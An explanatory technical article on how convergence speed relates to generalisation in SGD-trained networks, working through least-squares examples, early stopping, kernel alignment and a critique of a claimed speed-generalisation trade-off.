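# Convergence speed and generalisation in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

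## What do "converging fast" and "generalising well" mean?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a family of algorithms for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes them step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers judge training by convergence speed, which is how quickly the errors on those examples shrink, and by generalisation, which is how well the network handles examples it wasn't trained on. They have disagreed since at least the mid-2010s about whether fast convergence and good generalisation conflict. If networks that generalise better also converge more slowly, practitioners could take a slow training run as a good sign.

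Both phrases have several meanings, and the answer can change with the meaning.

### Training by gradient steps

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, and let $w$ stand for the whole list of weights. For each example $i$, a loss $f_i(w)$ measures how badly the network does on it with those weights. The training loss is the average,

$$R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w).$$

The goal is a low test loss, which is the average loss over all the examples that the same source could produce. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so training minimises $R_n$ instead.

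Gradient descent (GD) computes the gradient of $R_n$, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f_i(w_k).$$

The number $\alpha$ is the learning rate, or step size. If it is very small, progress is slow; if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can grow. Every step of GD needs the gradient of all $n$ examples. SGD uses a small random batch $B_k$ instead:

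$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\alpha}{|B_k|}\sum_{i\in B_k}\nabla f_i(w_k).$$

The batch size is the number of examples in the batch, $|B_k|$, and an epoch is one full pass through the training set. With 50,000 examples and a batch size of 100, GD takes one step per epoch and SGD takes 500. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) gives 0.01 and 0.1 as common learning rates for SGD.

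*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) illustrates the advantage of small batches with a training set made of ten copies of a smaller set. GD needs ten times the computation per step to get the same gradient, while an SGD step takes no more computation than before. Real data sets rarely contain exact copies, but they contain many near-copies. Far from the minimum, almost every example's gradient points the same way, so a randomly chosen one gives a good direction for the step. Close to the minimum, the gradients point in different directions, so a single step may well go the wrong way and progress slows sharply, often after only an epoch or two.

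Whether SGD reuses examples also matters. In one-pass training, SGD uses each example once, so each batch gradient is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss. From the second epoch on, the estimate is biased because the weights already depend on the reused examples, and the steps follow the training loss instead. Small data sets usually need many passes. Language models learn from so much text that a single pass was long the natural choice, but *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) notes that their training is now entering a "data-constrained" regime. Researchers have begun to compare one pass with several.

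### Three ways to measure speed

The simplest measure of convergence speed is the number of steps until the training loss reaches a set level. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) used this measure for a large collection of image classifiers in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They recorded how many steps each classifier needed to reduce its cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, to 0.1, and how many more it needed to reach 0.01.

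Theorists more often compare how fast the loss approaches its minimum as the number of steps $k$ grows. If the training loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with at least some curvature in every direction), the gap between GD's loss and the minimum shrinks by a constant factor per step, like $\rho^k$ with $\rho$ below 1. This is called linear convergence. For SGD with a suitably shrinking learning rate, the gap shrinks only like $1/k$, which is sublinear and eventually far slower. But this comparison ignores the work each step takes. According to Bottou and colleagues, the total work to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum grows like $n\log(1/\epsilon)$ for GD and like $1/\epsilon$ for SGD, so which algorithm is faster depends on the accuracy required. With a million examples and constants ignored, coming within 0.001 takes GD about 7 million example gradients and SGD about 1,000,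 while coming within one hundred-millionth takes GD about 18 million and SGD 100 million.

The third measure is elapsed time. Counting steps is adequate when all steps take the same time, as *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) acknowledges, but newer optimisers often use extra computation to take better steps. That paper introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long each training algorithm takes to reach a target on fixed hardware and networks. In the latest results, which Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, 13 entries competed on nine tasks. One implementation of Muon, an optimiser that transforms the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole, scored slightly better by steps than by time, because its steps are slow. The choice of target mattered more. When the benchmark's organisers made every target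 12% easier, another implementation of Muon rose from sixth place to first. With targets 10% easier, a standard baseline needed about 5% of its original time on a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, but about 75% on language modelling.

AlgoPerf sets its targets on held-out data, not on the training loss. An algorithm that reduced the training loss quickly but did badly on new examples would count as slow, or as a failure. The ranking is useful to someone who wants a good model soon, but it combines convergence speed with generalisation, so it cannot show on its own whether improving one worsens the other.

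### Test error and the generalisation gap

Test error is the error on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A small gap sounds like good generalisation, and many theorems bound the gap because it is the easier quantity to bound. But a model can have the smaller gap and still be the worse model. Here are invented figures for a program that sorts images into ten equally common classes:

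| | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, guessing | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Model A, after a short run | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| Model B, after a long run | 0% | 9% | 9 points |

Model A's gap is a third of model B's, yet model A makes more mistakes on new images. The untrained network has no gap and is useless. So a proof that short training keeps the gap small does not show that short training gives a good model unless the training error is also low.

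The two measures are equal when training error is zero, as for model B. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, point out that splitting test error into training error plus gap then explains nothing, because the gap is the whole test error. Their experiments also show that the gap can be a poor guide to test error. They trained the same networks on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and on 5 million images in one pass, with the same number of steps. The test errors were similar, even though the repeated passes produced a large gap between training and test error.

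Theorists also use the excess risk, which is how far a model's test error is above the lowest that any setting of its parameters could reach. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that the excess risk can be small while the generalisation gap is large. In the convex problems it studies, one pass of SGD over $n$ examples brings the excess risk down to the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which no method can beat in the worst case. Yet in some of these problems, the training loss after that pass is above the test loss by an amount that does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the gap is negative under the sign convention above.

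Papers on this subject use similar terms for different quantities. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) uses "generalization error" for the difference between training and test loss. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) uses "generalization gap" for how much worse networks trained with large batches do on new data than networks trained with small batches.

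### Why the path can matter

Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters that many different settings of them fit the training data exactly. The training loss is zero for all of these settings, but their test errors can differ widely. Which one a run ends at depends on the starting point, the algorithm and how the model is parameterised. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines implicit regularisation as the tendency of the training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others with no penalty added to the loss.

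Suppose a model has two weights, and its output is $x_1$ times the first input plus $x_2$ times the second. The only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 1, so every pair of weights on the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 1$ fits it perfectly. If GD starts from zero, each step is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights move along that direction and stop at (0.2, 0.4), the point on the line closest to the origin. If we instead write each weight as the square of another number and train those numbers from a start close to zero, weights near zero move very slowly. With infinitesimally small steps, the run then ends near (0, 0.5), which fits the same example equally well.

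Neither solution is better in itself. If only the second input matters, the second solution is right and the first makes mistakes on new examples; for the inputs 2 and 0 it predicts 0.4 where the correct output is 0. If the true weights are (0.2, 0.4), the second solution makes the mistakes. Zhao therefore warns against reading the term as a promise of good generalisation. Changing the algorithm can also change the solution. According to *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025), when the task is to separate two classes, GD approaches the boundary with the widest margin in ordinary distance, whereas coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, approaches one that relies on fewer inputs.

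Faster convergence need not change the solution that training reaches. Zhao shows that training the squared weights is equivalent, for infinitesimal steps, to running mirror descent on the original weights four times as fast. Both follow the same path to the same solution, but one arrives sooner. If a slower run does end at a better solution, it must have followed a different path or stopped at a different point on the same one.

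### What is being compared with what

Claims about speed and generalisation rest on three kinds of comparison. A researcher can keep the network and data fixed and change the learning rate, batch size or optimiser. They can keep the training procedure fixed and change the network, for instance by adding layers, to see whether the design that learns faster also has the lower test error. Or they can compare the test error at successive steps of a single run, as in early stopping. Bottou and colleagues describe how stopping a run before the training loss reaches its minimum often gives a lower test error, so the length of training is in effect a setting to tune.

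A trade-off in one comparison implies nothing about the others. Suppose a run reaches its lowest test error, 8%, at step 1,000, and the error rises after that. We can't infer from that curve whether the same network trained with a tenth of the learning rate would reach a minimum of 7% or 9%, or how a deeper network would perform.

In Jiang and colleagues' data, the relationship between convergence speed and generalisation changes direction depending on which setting varies. They trained 2,187 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, with three choices for each of seven settings, and stopped each at roughly the same training loss. They then ranked the networks by the steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1 and by the generalisation gap, and measured how well the rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). Among networks that differed only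 in batch size, the agreement was −0.66, so those that took more steps tended to have a smaller gap. Among networks that differed only in depth, it was +0.44, so the slower ones tended to have a larger gap. For width it was close to zero. These results come from small networks from 2019 and a single data set, but they are enough to refute any rule that slow convergence is always a good sign or always a bad one.

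The stopping rule also needs care, because comparing the same networks after equal steps and at equal loss can lead to different conclusions. Jiang and colleagues found that when they stopped all networks after the same number of epochs, the faster ones had fitted the training data more closely, and training loss became a good predictor of generalisation.

### Two opposed intuitions

The first intuition is that fewer steps leave less time to overfit, that is, to fit accidents of the training examples that do not recur in new data. Hardt and colleagues formalised this with bounds on the gap that grow with the number of steps. More recently, Vansover-Hager and colleagues showed that in worst-case convex problems, where the loss functions may have kinks, the learning rate that is ideal for one pass can lead to an excess risk of constant size after just one more pass.

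The opposite intuition is that a slower search finds better solutions. Hoffer and colleagues argued that the distance between the weights and their starting point grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so reaching distant and possibly better regions (flat minima, in their account) takes a long time. When they trained with large batches for as many steps as with small ones, and adjusted the learning rate and normalisation to match, large-batch training no longer did worse on new data. More training can also help in linear regression. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, *k* passes over *n* examples reach a test error of the same order as one pass over *kn* fresh examples, up to a limit on *k*.

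*Train faster, generalize better* and *Train longer, generalize better* don't contradict each other, despite their titles, because they concern different things. Hardt and colleagues bound the generalisation gap, and model A in the table above would have the smaller gap. Hoffer and colleagues measure one network's performance on new data under different training regimes. Hardt and colleagues also suggest designing architectures on which SGD converges fastest. That advice is about choosing between networks, so it goes beyond their bounds, which track a given training procedure as its steps accumulate.

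## How are speed and test error linked in least squares?

Least-squares regression fits a linear function to data by minimising the average squared error. Exact formulas exist for both the speed of GD and the test error of the resulting model, so the link between them can be worked out exactly. In the lecture notes *A Toy Model*, Grosse (2021) advises checking whether puzzling behaviour in neural networks already appears in linear regression.

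### Learning one direction at a time

Suppose an output $y$ depends on a list of inputs $x$ through $y = x\cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights and the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The model predicts $x\cdot w$, and GD adjusts $w$ to reduce half the mean squared error on $n$ examples. The learning rate is $\eta$ and the number of steps is $t$.

The speed of GD depends on the second-moment matrix of the inputs, $H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the mean square of the inputs along direction $i$. The gradient of the loss is $H(w-\hat w)$, where $\hat w$ is the least-squares solution, the weights with the lowest training loss. If we measure the weights along the eigenvectors, each direction evolves on its own:

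$$w_{i,t+1} - \hat w_i = (1-\eta\lambda_i)\,(w_{i,t} - \hat w_i).$$

So every step removes the same fraction, $\eta\lambda_i$, of the distance that remains. If training starts from zero, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w_{i,t} = (1-s_i)\,\hat w_i, \qquad s_i = (1-\eta\lambda_i)^t.$$

The number $s_i$ is the untrained fraction of direction $i$. When $\eta\lambda_i$ is 0.5, an eighth remains after three steps; when it is 0.005, half remains after 138. GD therefore learns directions with larger eigenvalues faster. A higher learning rate speeds up both fast and slow directions, but Grosse shows that GD diverges once $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. This limits how much a higher learning rate can shorten full convergence, which takes as long as the slowest direction needs.

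Test error depends on how far the weights are from $w^*$, and even the least-squares solution misses it, because it fits the noise in the training outputs along with the signal. Its error in direction $i$ has variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$. If new inputs have the same second moments as the training inputs, the expected excess risk after $t$ steps is

$$\sum_i \left[\lambda_i (w_i^*)^2 s_i^2 + (1-s_i)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right].$$

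Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive the same expression for infinitesimally small steps.

The first term is signal that the model has yet to learn. The quantity $\lambda_i (w_i^*)^2$ is the part of the output's variation that direction $i$ explains, and the term shrinks to zero during training. The second term is noise that the weights have fitted, and it grows from zero to $\sigma^2/n$. A fully trained direction adds $\sigma^2/n to the risk, regardless of how fast it is learned or whether it carries any signal. Training a direction fully is therefore better than leaving it untouched only if its signal exceeds $\sigma^2/n$.

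This is not visible in the training error. Its expected height above the minimum is $\sum_i s_i^2\,[\lambda_i (w_i^*)^2 + \sigma^2/n]$. The contribution from every direction falls at every step, and fitting noise lowers the error just as fitting signal does.

### Two models of the same data

Suppose two inputs, $u$ and $v$, are uncorrelated and each have a mean square of 1. The output is $u$ plus noise with variance 1, and there are 100 examples. Model A uses $u$ and $v/10$ as its features, and model B uses $u/10$ and $v$. Both models can express the same functions, and both have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. However, model A's true weights are 1 in the fast direction and 0 in the slow one, while model B's are 0 and 10, because $u/10$ must be multiplied by 10 to recover $u$.

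With a learning rate of 1, each step removes all of the remaining distance in the fast direction and 1% of it in the slow direction. The formulas give these values:

| Steps | A: training error above minimum | A: excess risk | B: training error above minimum | B: excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0140 | 0.135 | 0.148 |
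| 459 | 0.000001 | 0.0198 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Convergence | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |

Model A learns all of its signal in one step. After that, the training error falls only because the model fits noise in the slow direction, which doubles the excess risk. In its first step, Model B fits a direction that contains only noise, and it then learns 1% of the remaining signal per step. Its excess risk is lowest at about step 459 and rises by half a percent if training continues forever.

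Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which here is $H$, so all directions learn at the same speed. It reaches the least-squares solution in one step, with an excess risk of 0.0200 in both models. This works very well for model B, where it saves 458 steps and is almost as accurate as GD, but poorly for model A, where a single step of GD gives half the excess risk.

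So even in this small problem, whether faster training goes with lower or higher test error depends on where the target lies. If the target lies in fast directions, fitting the rest of the training data quickly increases test error. If it lies in slow directions, GD is slow and stopping it early increases test error. Noise also matters. Without noise, the second term of the risk vanishes, and reaching the minimum sooner is never worse. When the noise variance is 25 instead of 1, model B does best if stopped at step 160, where its excess risk is 0.45, compared with 0.50 at convergence. The difference between the models also depends on when training stops, and it disappears at convergence because A and B then compute the same function.

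Whether the faster model also generalises better depends on how speed is measured. Near the end of training the slowest direction dominates the training loss, as Grosse points out, so both models finish with the same rate of decay, about 2% per step, and are equally fast by that measure. If speed means the number of steps until the expected training error is within 0.01 of its minimum, model A is faster, taking one step while model B takes 230. Model A also has the lower excess risk when each model reaches that threshold, 0.010 compared with 0.028 for model B.

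Reducing the learning rate alone slows training without noticeably improving the result. At $\eta = 0.1$, model A reaches its lowest excess risk after about 44 steps instead of one, and that risk is 0.0099 instead of 0.0100.

### Early stopping as a penalty on large weights

After $t$ steps, GD has mostly learned the directions whose eigenvalues are well above $1/(\eta t)$ and has learned little along those with eigenvalues well below it. In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) compare this effect to a low-pass filter, which lets slow variations in a signal through and blocks rapid ones.

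Ridge regression has a similar effect, although it has no training time. It minimises the mean squared error plus $\mu\|w\|^2$, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and leaves a fraction $\mu/(\lambda_i+\mu)$ of each direction unlearned. If $\mu = 1/(\eta t)$, the two methods treat the directions similarly, but the unlearned fraction falls more gradually with $\lambda_i$ for ridge. In the example above, 100 steps of GD leave none of the fast direction and 37% of the slow one unlearned, while ridge with $\mu = 0.01$ leaves 1% and 50%.

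Ali and colleagues proved that each iterate of GD exactly solves a penalised least-squares problem whose penalty is heavier on slow directions and shrinks with time. In the example, the penalty after 100 steps is 0 on the fast direction and about 0.0058 on the slow one. After 459 steps, the penalty on the slow direction is 0.0001. Ali and colleagues also proved that, with infinitesimal steps, GD's error on the training inputs with fresh noise is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with the matching penalty, whatever the target and whenever training stops. The factor is at most 1.22 if the target has no preferred direction and both methods use their best setting. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 parameters, the lowest risks of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

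For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the 1.69 bound only on average over targets with no preferred direction, and left open whether it held for each target. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) showed that, under assumptions on the distribution of the inputs, for any ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which GD's excess risk is at most a constant factor higher than ridge's. This settled the question except for the size of the constant. On some problems, ridge's excess risk exceeds GD's by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples, even with the best penalty.

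Ridge does worse than GD when the target lies strongly in fast directions, because a penalty large enough to suppress the noise also shrinks the signal. In model A, ridge with the best penalty, about 0.03, has an excess risk of 0.0109, while one step of GD gives 0.0100. Yao and colleagues had already described this weakness, known as saturation, using a number $r$ for how strongly the target concentrates in fast directions. Once $r$ passes 1, the part of ridge's error that comes from its penalty stops improving, while the corresponding error of GD continues to fall like $t^{-r}$. Wu and colleagues show that GD reaches the best possible rate for every $r$ when the eigenvalues decay like a power law. One-pass SGD falls short when too much of the target lies in slow directions, because a single pass through the data is too short to learn it.

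The bounds of Yao and colleagues also show how alignment between the target and the fast directions affects speed. With a constant learning rate, they bound the square root of the excess risk by the sum of a noise term that grows like $t/\sqrt{n}$ and a term for the signal not yet learned that falls like $t^{-r}$, where $r$ is larger for better-aligned targets. The two terms balance at about $n^{1/(2r+2)}$ steps. With 10,000 examples and constants left out, a target with $r = 1$ needs 10 steps and has an error bound of 0.1, while a target with $r = 3$ needs 4 steps and has a bound of 0.03. Better alignment therefore reduces both the number of steps and the error bound, though Yao and colleagues note that their upper bounds are not the best possible.

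If the learning rate instead shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, the guarantee for $r = 1$ stays the same up to constants, but the run takes about 100 steps instead of 10. *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani, 2020) shows, in a continuous-time approximation, that replacing GD with SGD adds variance to the path through the random choice of batches but leaves its bias unchanged.

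These results assume that we know when to stop, but the rule of Yao and colleagues requires $r$, which nobody knows in practice. *Early Stopping and Non-Parametric Regression* (2014) gives a rule that uses only the training data, with no held-out examples, and proves that it reaches the best possible rates for several classes of problem. Later work extends such results to classification. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) describes refined bounds for early-stopped logistic regression, whereas most earlier work studied only the limit of GD after infinite time. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves that, on data from a mixture of Gaussians, no classifier does better in the worst case, up to constants, than GD stopped at the right time. However, that stopping time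 depends on quantities the learner cannot observe.

### When there are about as many parameters as examples

The risk formula assumed that the training inputs vary in the same way as new ones, which is reasonable for two weights and 100 examples. When the numbers of weights and examples are similar, some directions look slow only because few of the examples happen to vary along them, although new inputs will vary along them as much as along any other.

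Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved this case for random Gaussian inputs and randomly drawn true weights. In their formula, each fully trained direction adds noise to the test error in proportion to $1/\lambda_i$, whereas every direction added the same amount in the case above. The slowest directions therefore do the most harm once GD has learned them. Convergence takes a time of order $1/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue above zero, and the harm from training that long also grows with $1/\lambda_{\min}$.

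For large problems, random matrix theory gives $\lambda_{\min}$ as $(\sqrt{\alpha}-1)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per parameter. This is about 0.17 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.09 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and zero at $\alpha = 1$. Across models, slow convergence therefore goes with high test error. A model with as many parameters as examples takes the longest to converge and has by far the worst test error if training runs to the end, while models with clearly more or clearly fewer parameters converge sooner and do better.

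With half as many examples as parameters, half of the eigenvalues are zero. GD never changes the weights in those directions, which Advani and Saxe call a frozen subspace, so large initial weights there do harm that longer or faster training cannot repair. With small initial weights and a signal five times as strong as the noise, early stopping came within 3% of ridge regression with the best penalty, which no method can beat under Advani and Saxe's assumptions.

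The same paper has two formulas for training time that respond to noise in opposite ways. For a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the best time to stop is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log(1 + \lambda\cdot\mathrm{SNR}),$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by that of the noise. At $\lambda = 1$, raising the ratio from 5 to 50 moves the best stopping time from 1.8 to 3.9 units. Cleaner data justify a longer run, and they also give a lower test error. But the time needed to memorise the training set goes the other way. At half an example per parameter, the formula for reaching a training error of about 0.001 gives 33 units at a ratio of 5 and 27 units at a ratio of 50, since noisy outputs take slightly longer to fit. Someone who compared the two data sets by best stopping time would conclude that slower goes with better, and someone who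 compared them by time to fit would conclude the opposite.

Advani and Saxe apply the first formula to models as well. Of two transformations of the same inputs, the one that reveals more signal needs longer training, ends with larger weights and generalises better.

Early stopping can also fail when there are many weak directions. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem in which one direction holds all the signal and at least $n^2$ others have tiny eigenvalues. Whenever GD stops, its excess risk is at least of order $n^{-0.2}$, whereas one-pass SGD reaches order $(\log n)/n$. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these are about 0.16 and 0.0009. GD does badly because there are enough weak directions to fit each training example separately, so the training error and its gradient vanish before GD has fully learned the signal, even if the data contain no noise. One-pass SGD avoids this because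 every step uses a fresh example. Such cases need a spectrum with a long, flat tail. When the eigenvalues decay quickly and smoothly, as in a power law, GD with the right stopping time is worse than one-pass SGD by at most a constant factor.

### Does the better model also fit faster?

Model A was faster and better than model B because its fast direction was the one that mattered for the target. The same idea applies to kernel regression, a form of least squares in which a similarity function between pairs of examples, called the kernel, replaces the list of features. Here the fast directions are the top eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between training examples, and a target is well aligned with the kernel if most of it lies along them. A very wide neural network trained with small steps behaves almost like kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, which comes from the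 network's linear approximation around its starting weights.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) measured this alignment for pairs of classes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, which explains why GD fits true labels sooner. *Do Kernel and Neural Embeddings Help in Training and Generalization?* (2019) changed the representation of the data and found that representations that brought the labels closer to the top eigenvectors improved both training speed and generalisation. Using images of the digits 4 and 9, *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) built one artificial target from the third and fifth eigenvectors and another from the 100th and 101st. Only the first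 target generalised well, and training error was a poor predictor of which one would.

A kernel can also align with features of the training labels that are not part of the target. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) compared a network's linear approximation at its random starting weights with the one after training. Training rotates the kernel so that its fast directions match the training labels. Regression with the rotated kernel converged much faster, but in one experiment its test accuracy was much lower than the initial kernel's. Training labels reflect both the target and peculiarities of the particular examples, so a model whose fast directions match the labels will fit quickly, but it will generalise well only if those directions also match the target.

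Even when a kernel suits the target, its training loss may not fall sooner. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods*, studied a target that stays the same when the input's coordinates are shifted in a cycle. They compared an ordinary kernel with one that has this symmetry built in. The symmetric kernel trained more slowly but generalised better.

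Suppose there are $d = 100$ coordinates and 1,000 examples. The ordinary kernel can learn only the linear part of the target from so few examples, and it fits them all, including their noise, in a training time somewhat above 1,000. The symmetric kernel can also learn the quadratic part, but this takes a training time of more than $d^2 = 10{,}000$. The two kernels learn any given part of the target at the same speed. The ordinary kernel finishes sooner because it can also fit the training examples using many directions that break the symmetry. This lowers its training loss quickly without learning any more of the target, much as in the problem constructed by Wu and colleagues.

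## Has the trade-off been proved for neural networks?

In least squares, faster training can go with lower or higher test error, depending on the target. Dutta and Rakshit (2020), in *Geometry Perspective of Estimating Learning Capability of Neural Networks*, claim that, for a broad class of networks trained by SGD on squared error, the better a network generalises, the more slowly it converges. If they were right, a slow run would be a sign of good generalisation whatever the task. They start from the familiar intuition that a slower search finds better solutions.

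### How the argument runs

Dutta and Rakshit write the function that a network computes as a weighted sum of $K$ basis functions, $c(x) = \sum_\mu \alpha_\mu \phi_\mu(x)$, and treat the coefficients $\alpha$ as the parameters that training adjusts. They let the number of examples go to infinity, and the mean squared error becomes

$$f = \sigma^2 + (\alpha-\bar\alpha)^\top A\,(\alpha-\bar\alpha), \qquad A_{\mu\nu} = \langle \phi_\mu(x)\,\phi_\nu(x)\rangle.$$

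Here $\bar\alpha$ is the best setting of the coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output noise, and the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. The matrix $A$ depends on the inputs and on the architecture, which fixes the basis functions.

As in least squares, this matrix determines the speed of training. If the coefficients can vary independently, their distance from $\bar\alpha$ shrinks like $\exp(-tA)$, which is $e^{-\lambda t}$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$.

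For generalisation, Dutta and Rakshit use a proxy. SGD with a constant learning rate doesn't normally come to rest, because the noise in the batch gradients keeps pushing the parameters around the minimum. They take the largest variance that the parameters reach as the network's "generalization capability", on the view that a wide spread indicates a wide, flat minimum and that flat minima generalise well. Their formula for it is

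$$\max \sigma_\alpha^2 \sim \frac{1}{\beta \det A}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2 \times \text{batch size}}{\text{learning rate}}.$$

The determinant $\det A$ is the product of the eigenvalues. The trade-off is that if one eigenvalue goes to zero while the others stay fixed, both the variance and the time to converge grow without limit. The paper also derives a curvature for the parameter space and a version of a conjecture from high-energy physics, but the trade-off doesn't depend on either. The paper reports no experiments, and no one appears to have published a reply or a test.

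### Errors in the proof

The theorem that contains the variance formula assumes that $A$ has only negative eigenvalues. (Strictly, it assumes this of a related matrix that allows for dependence between the coefficients, and that matrix equals $A$ when they are independent.) This is impossible. For any list of numbers $v$,

$$v^\top A v = \Big\langle \Big(\sum_\mu v_\mu \phi_\mu(x)\Big)^2 \Big\rangle \ge 0,$$

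because an average of squares can't be negative. The related matrix is an average of the same kind, so the theorem as stated applies to no network. A negative $A$ would also make the formula's variances negative. The most charitable reading drops the assumption and keeps the formula for positive $A$.

The proof then has to show that the parameters are in equilibrium when their variance is largest. It uses Liouville's theorem, which says that a system without friction preserves volume in the space of positions and velocities, so a wide spread of positions would require a narrow spread of velocities. But gradient descent behaves like a system with heavy friction. Under $\exp(-tA)$ with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, any area in the space of parameters shrinks to 36% of its size in one unit of time. The velocity is also proportional to the distance from the minimum, so a wider spread of positions means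 a wider spread of velocities. The proof could instead assume that SGD has reached a steady state, but it would then not show that the variance is at its maximum.

The last step wrongly treats a determinant as a variance. The derivation gives a covariance matrix of $A^{-1}/\beta$, whose determinant is the product of the variances in all $K$ directions. That product is $1/(\beta^K \det A)$, not $1/(\beta\det A)$. With a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, $\beta$ is 2,000. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, the two variances are 0.0005 and 0.05, and their product is 0.000025.

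Even if we accept both definitions, the trade-off does not always hold, because a small determinant does not require a slow direction. For example, a network with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 has a determinant of 0.01, while a network whose eigenvalues are both 0.05 has a determinant of 0.0025. The second network therefore has four times the "generalization capability", yet its slowest direction converges five times as fast.

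The formula also does not predict a trade-off when one network is trained in different ways. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the progress per step in slow directions. It also halves $\beta$, which doubles the proxy, so speed and the proxy rise together.

### Does the variance grow in slow directions?

The covariance $A^{-1}/\beta$ is itself doubtful, since it depends on the gradient noise being isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, described SGD's steady state by a potential, a function that is low where the weights spend most of their time. They proved that this potential equals the training loss only if the noise is isotropic. In the small image classifiers they measured, the noise was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the dimensions.

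Dutta and Rakshit connect the potential with the loss using a relation that Fioresi, Chaudhari and Soatto reached heuristically, by analogy with general relativity, in *A geometric interpretation of stochastic gradient descent using diffusion metrics* (2019). Dutta and Rakshit write the relation with the potential and the loss exchanged. This error doesn't affect their result, because they then discard the term that contains the noise covariance, and without it the potential and the loss are the same. But discarding that term amounts to assuming isotropic noise.

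Their own expression for the noise covariance near the minimum is $4\sigma^2 A$, which is not isotropic unless all the eigenvalues are equal. With this covariance, the noise along each eigenvector of $A$ is proportional to its eigenvalue $\lambda$, and so is the pull back towards the minimum. These cancel, so the variance in every direction is about $\sigma^2$ times the learning rate divided by the batch size, whatever $A$ is. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, give the same order of magnitude for linear regression. They also show that the noise vanishes in the steady state if the model has more parameters than examples, because each example's gradient is then zero at the minimum. The weights stop moving, and according to the proxy such a model would have no capacity to generalise.

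By the same balance, if the noise in a direction scales as $\lambda^\gamma$, the variance of the weights in that direction scales as $\lambda^{\gamma-1}$. The variance formula holds only if $\gamma = 0$. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) fitted $\gamma$ within single fully connected layers and found values of about 1 for squared error and above 1 for cross-entropy. They also proved an upper limit of 2. If an eigenvalue falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the variance rises a hundredfold when $\gamma$ is 0, stays the same when it is 1, and falls a hundredfold when it is 2.

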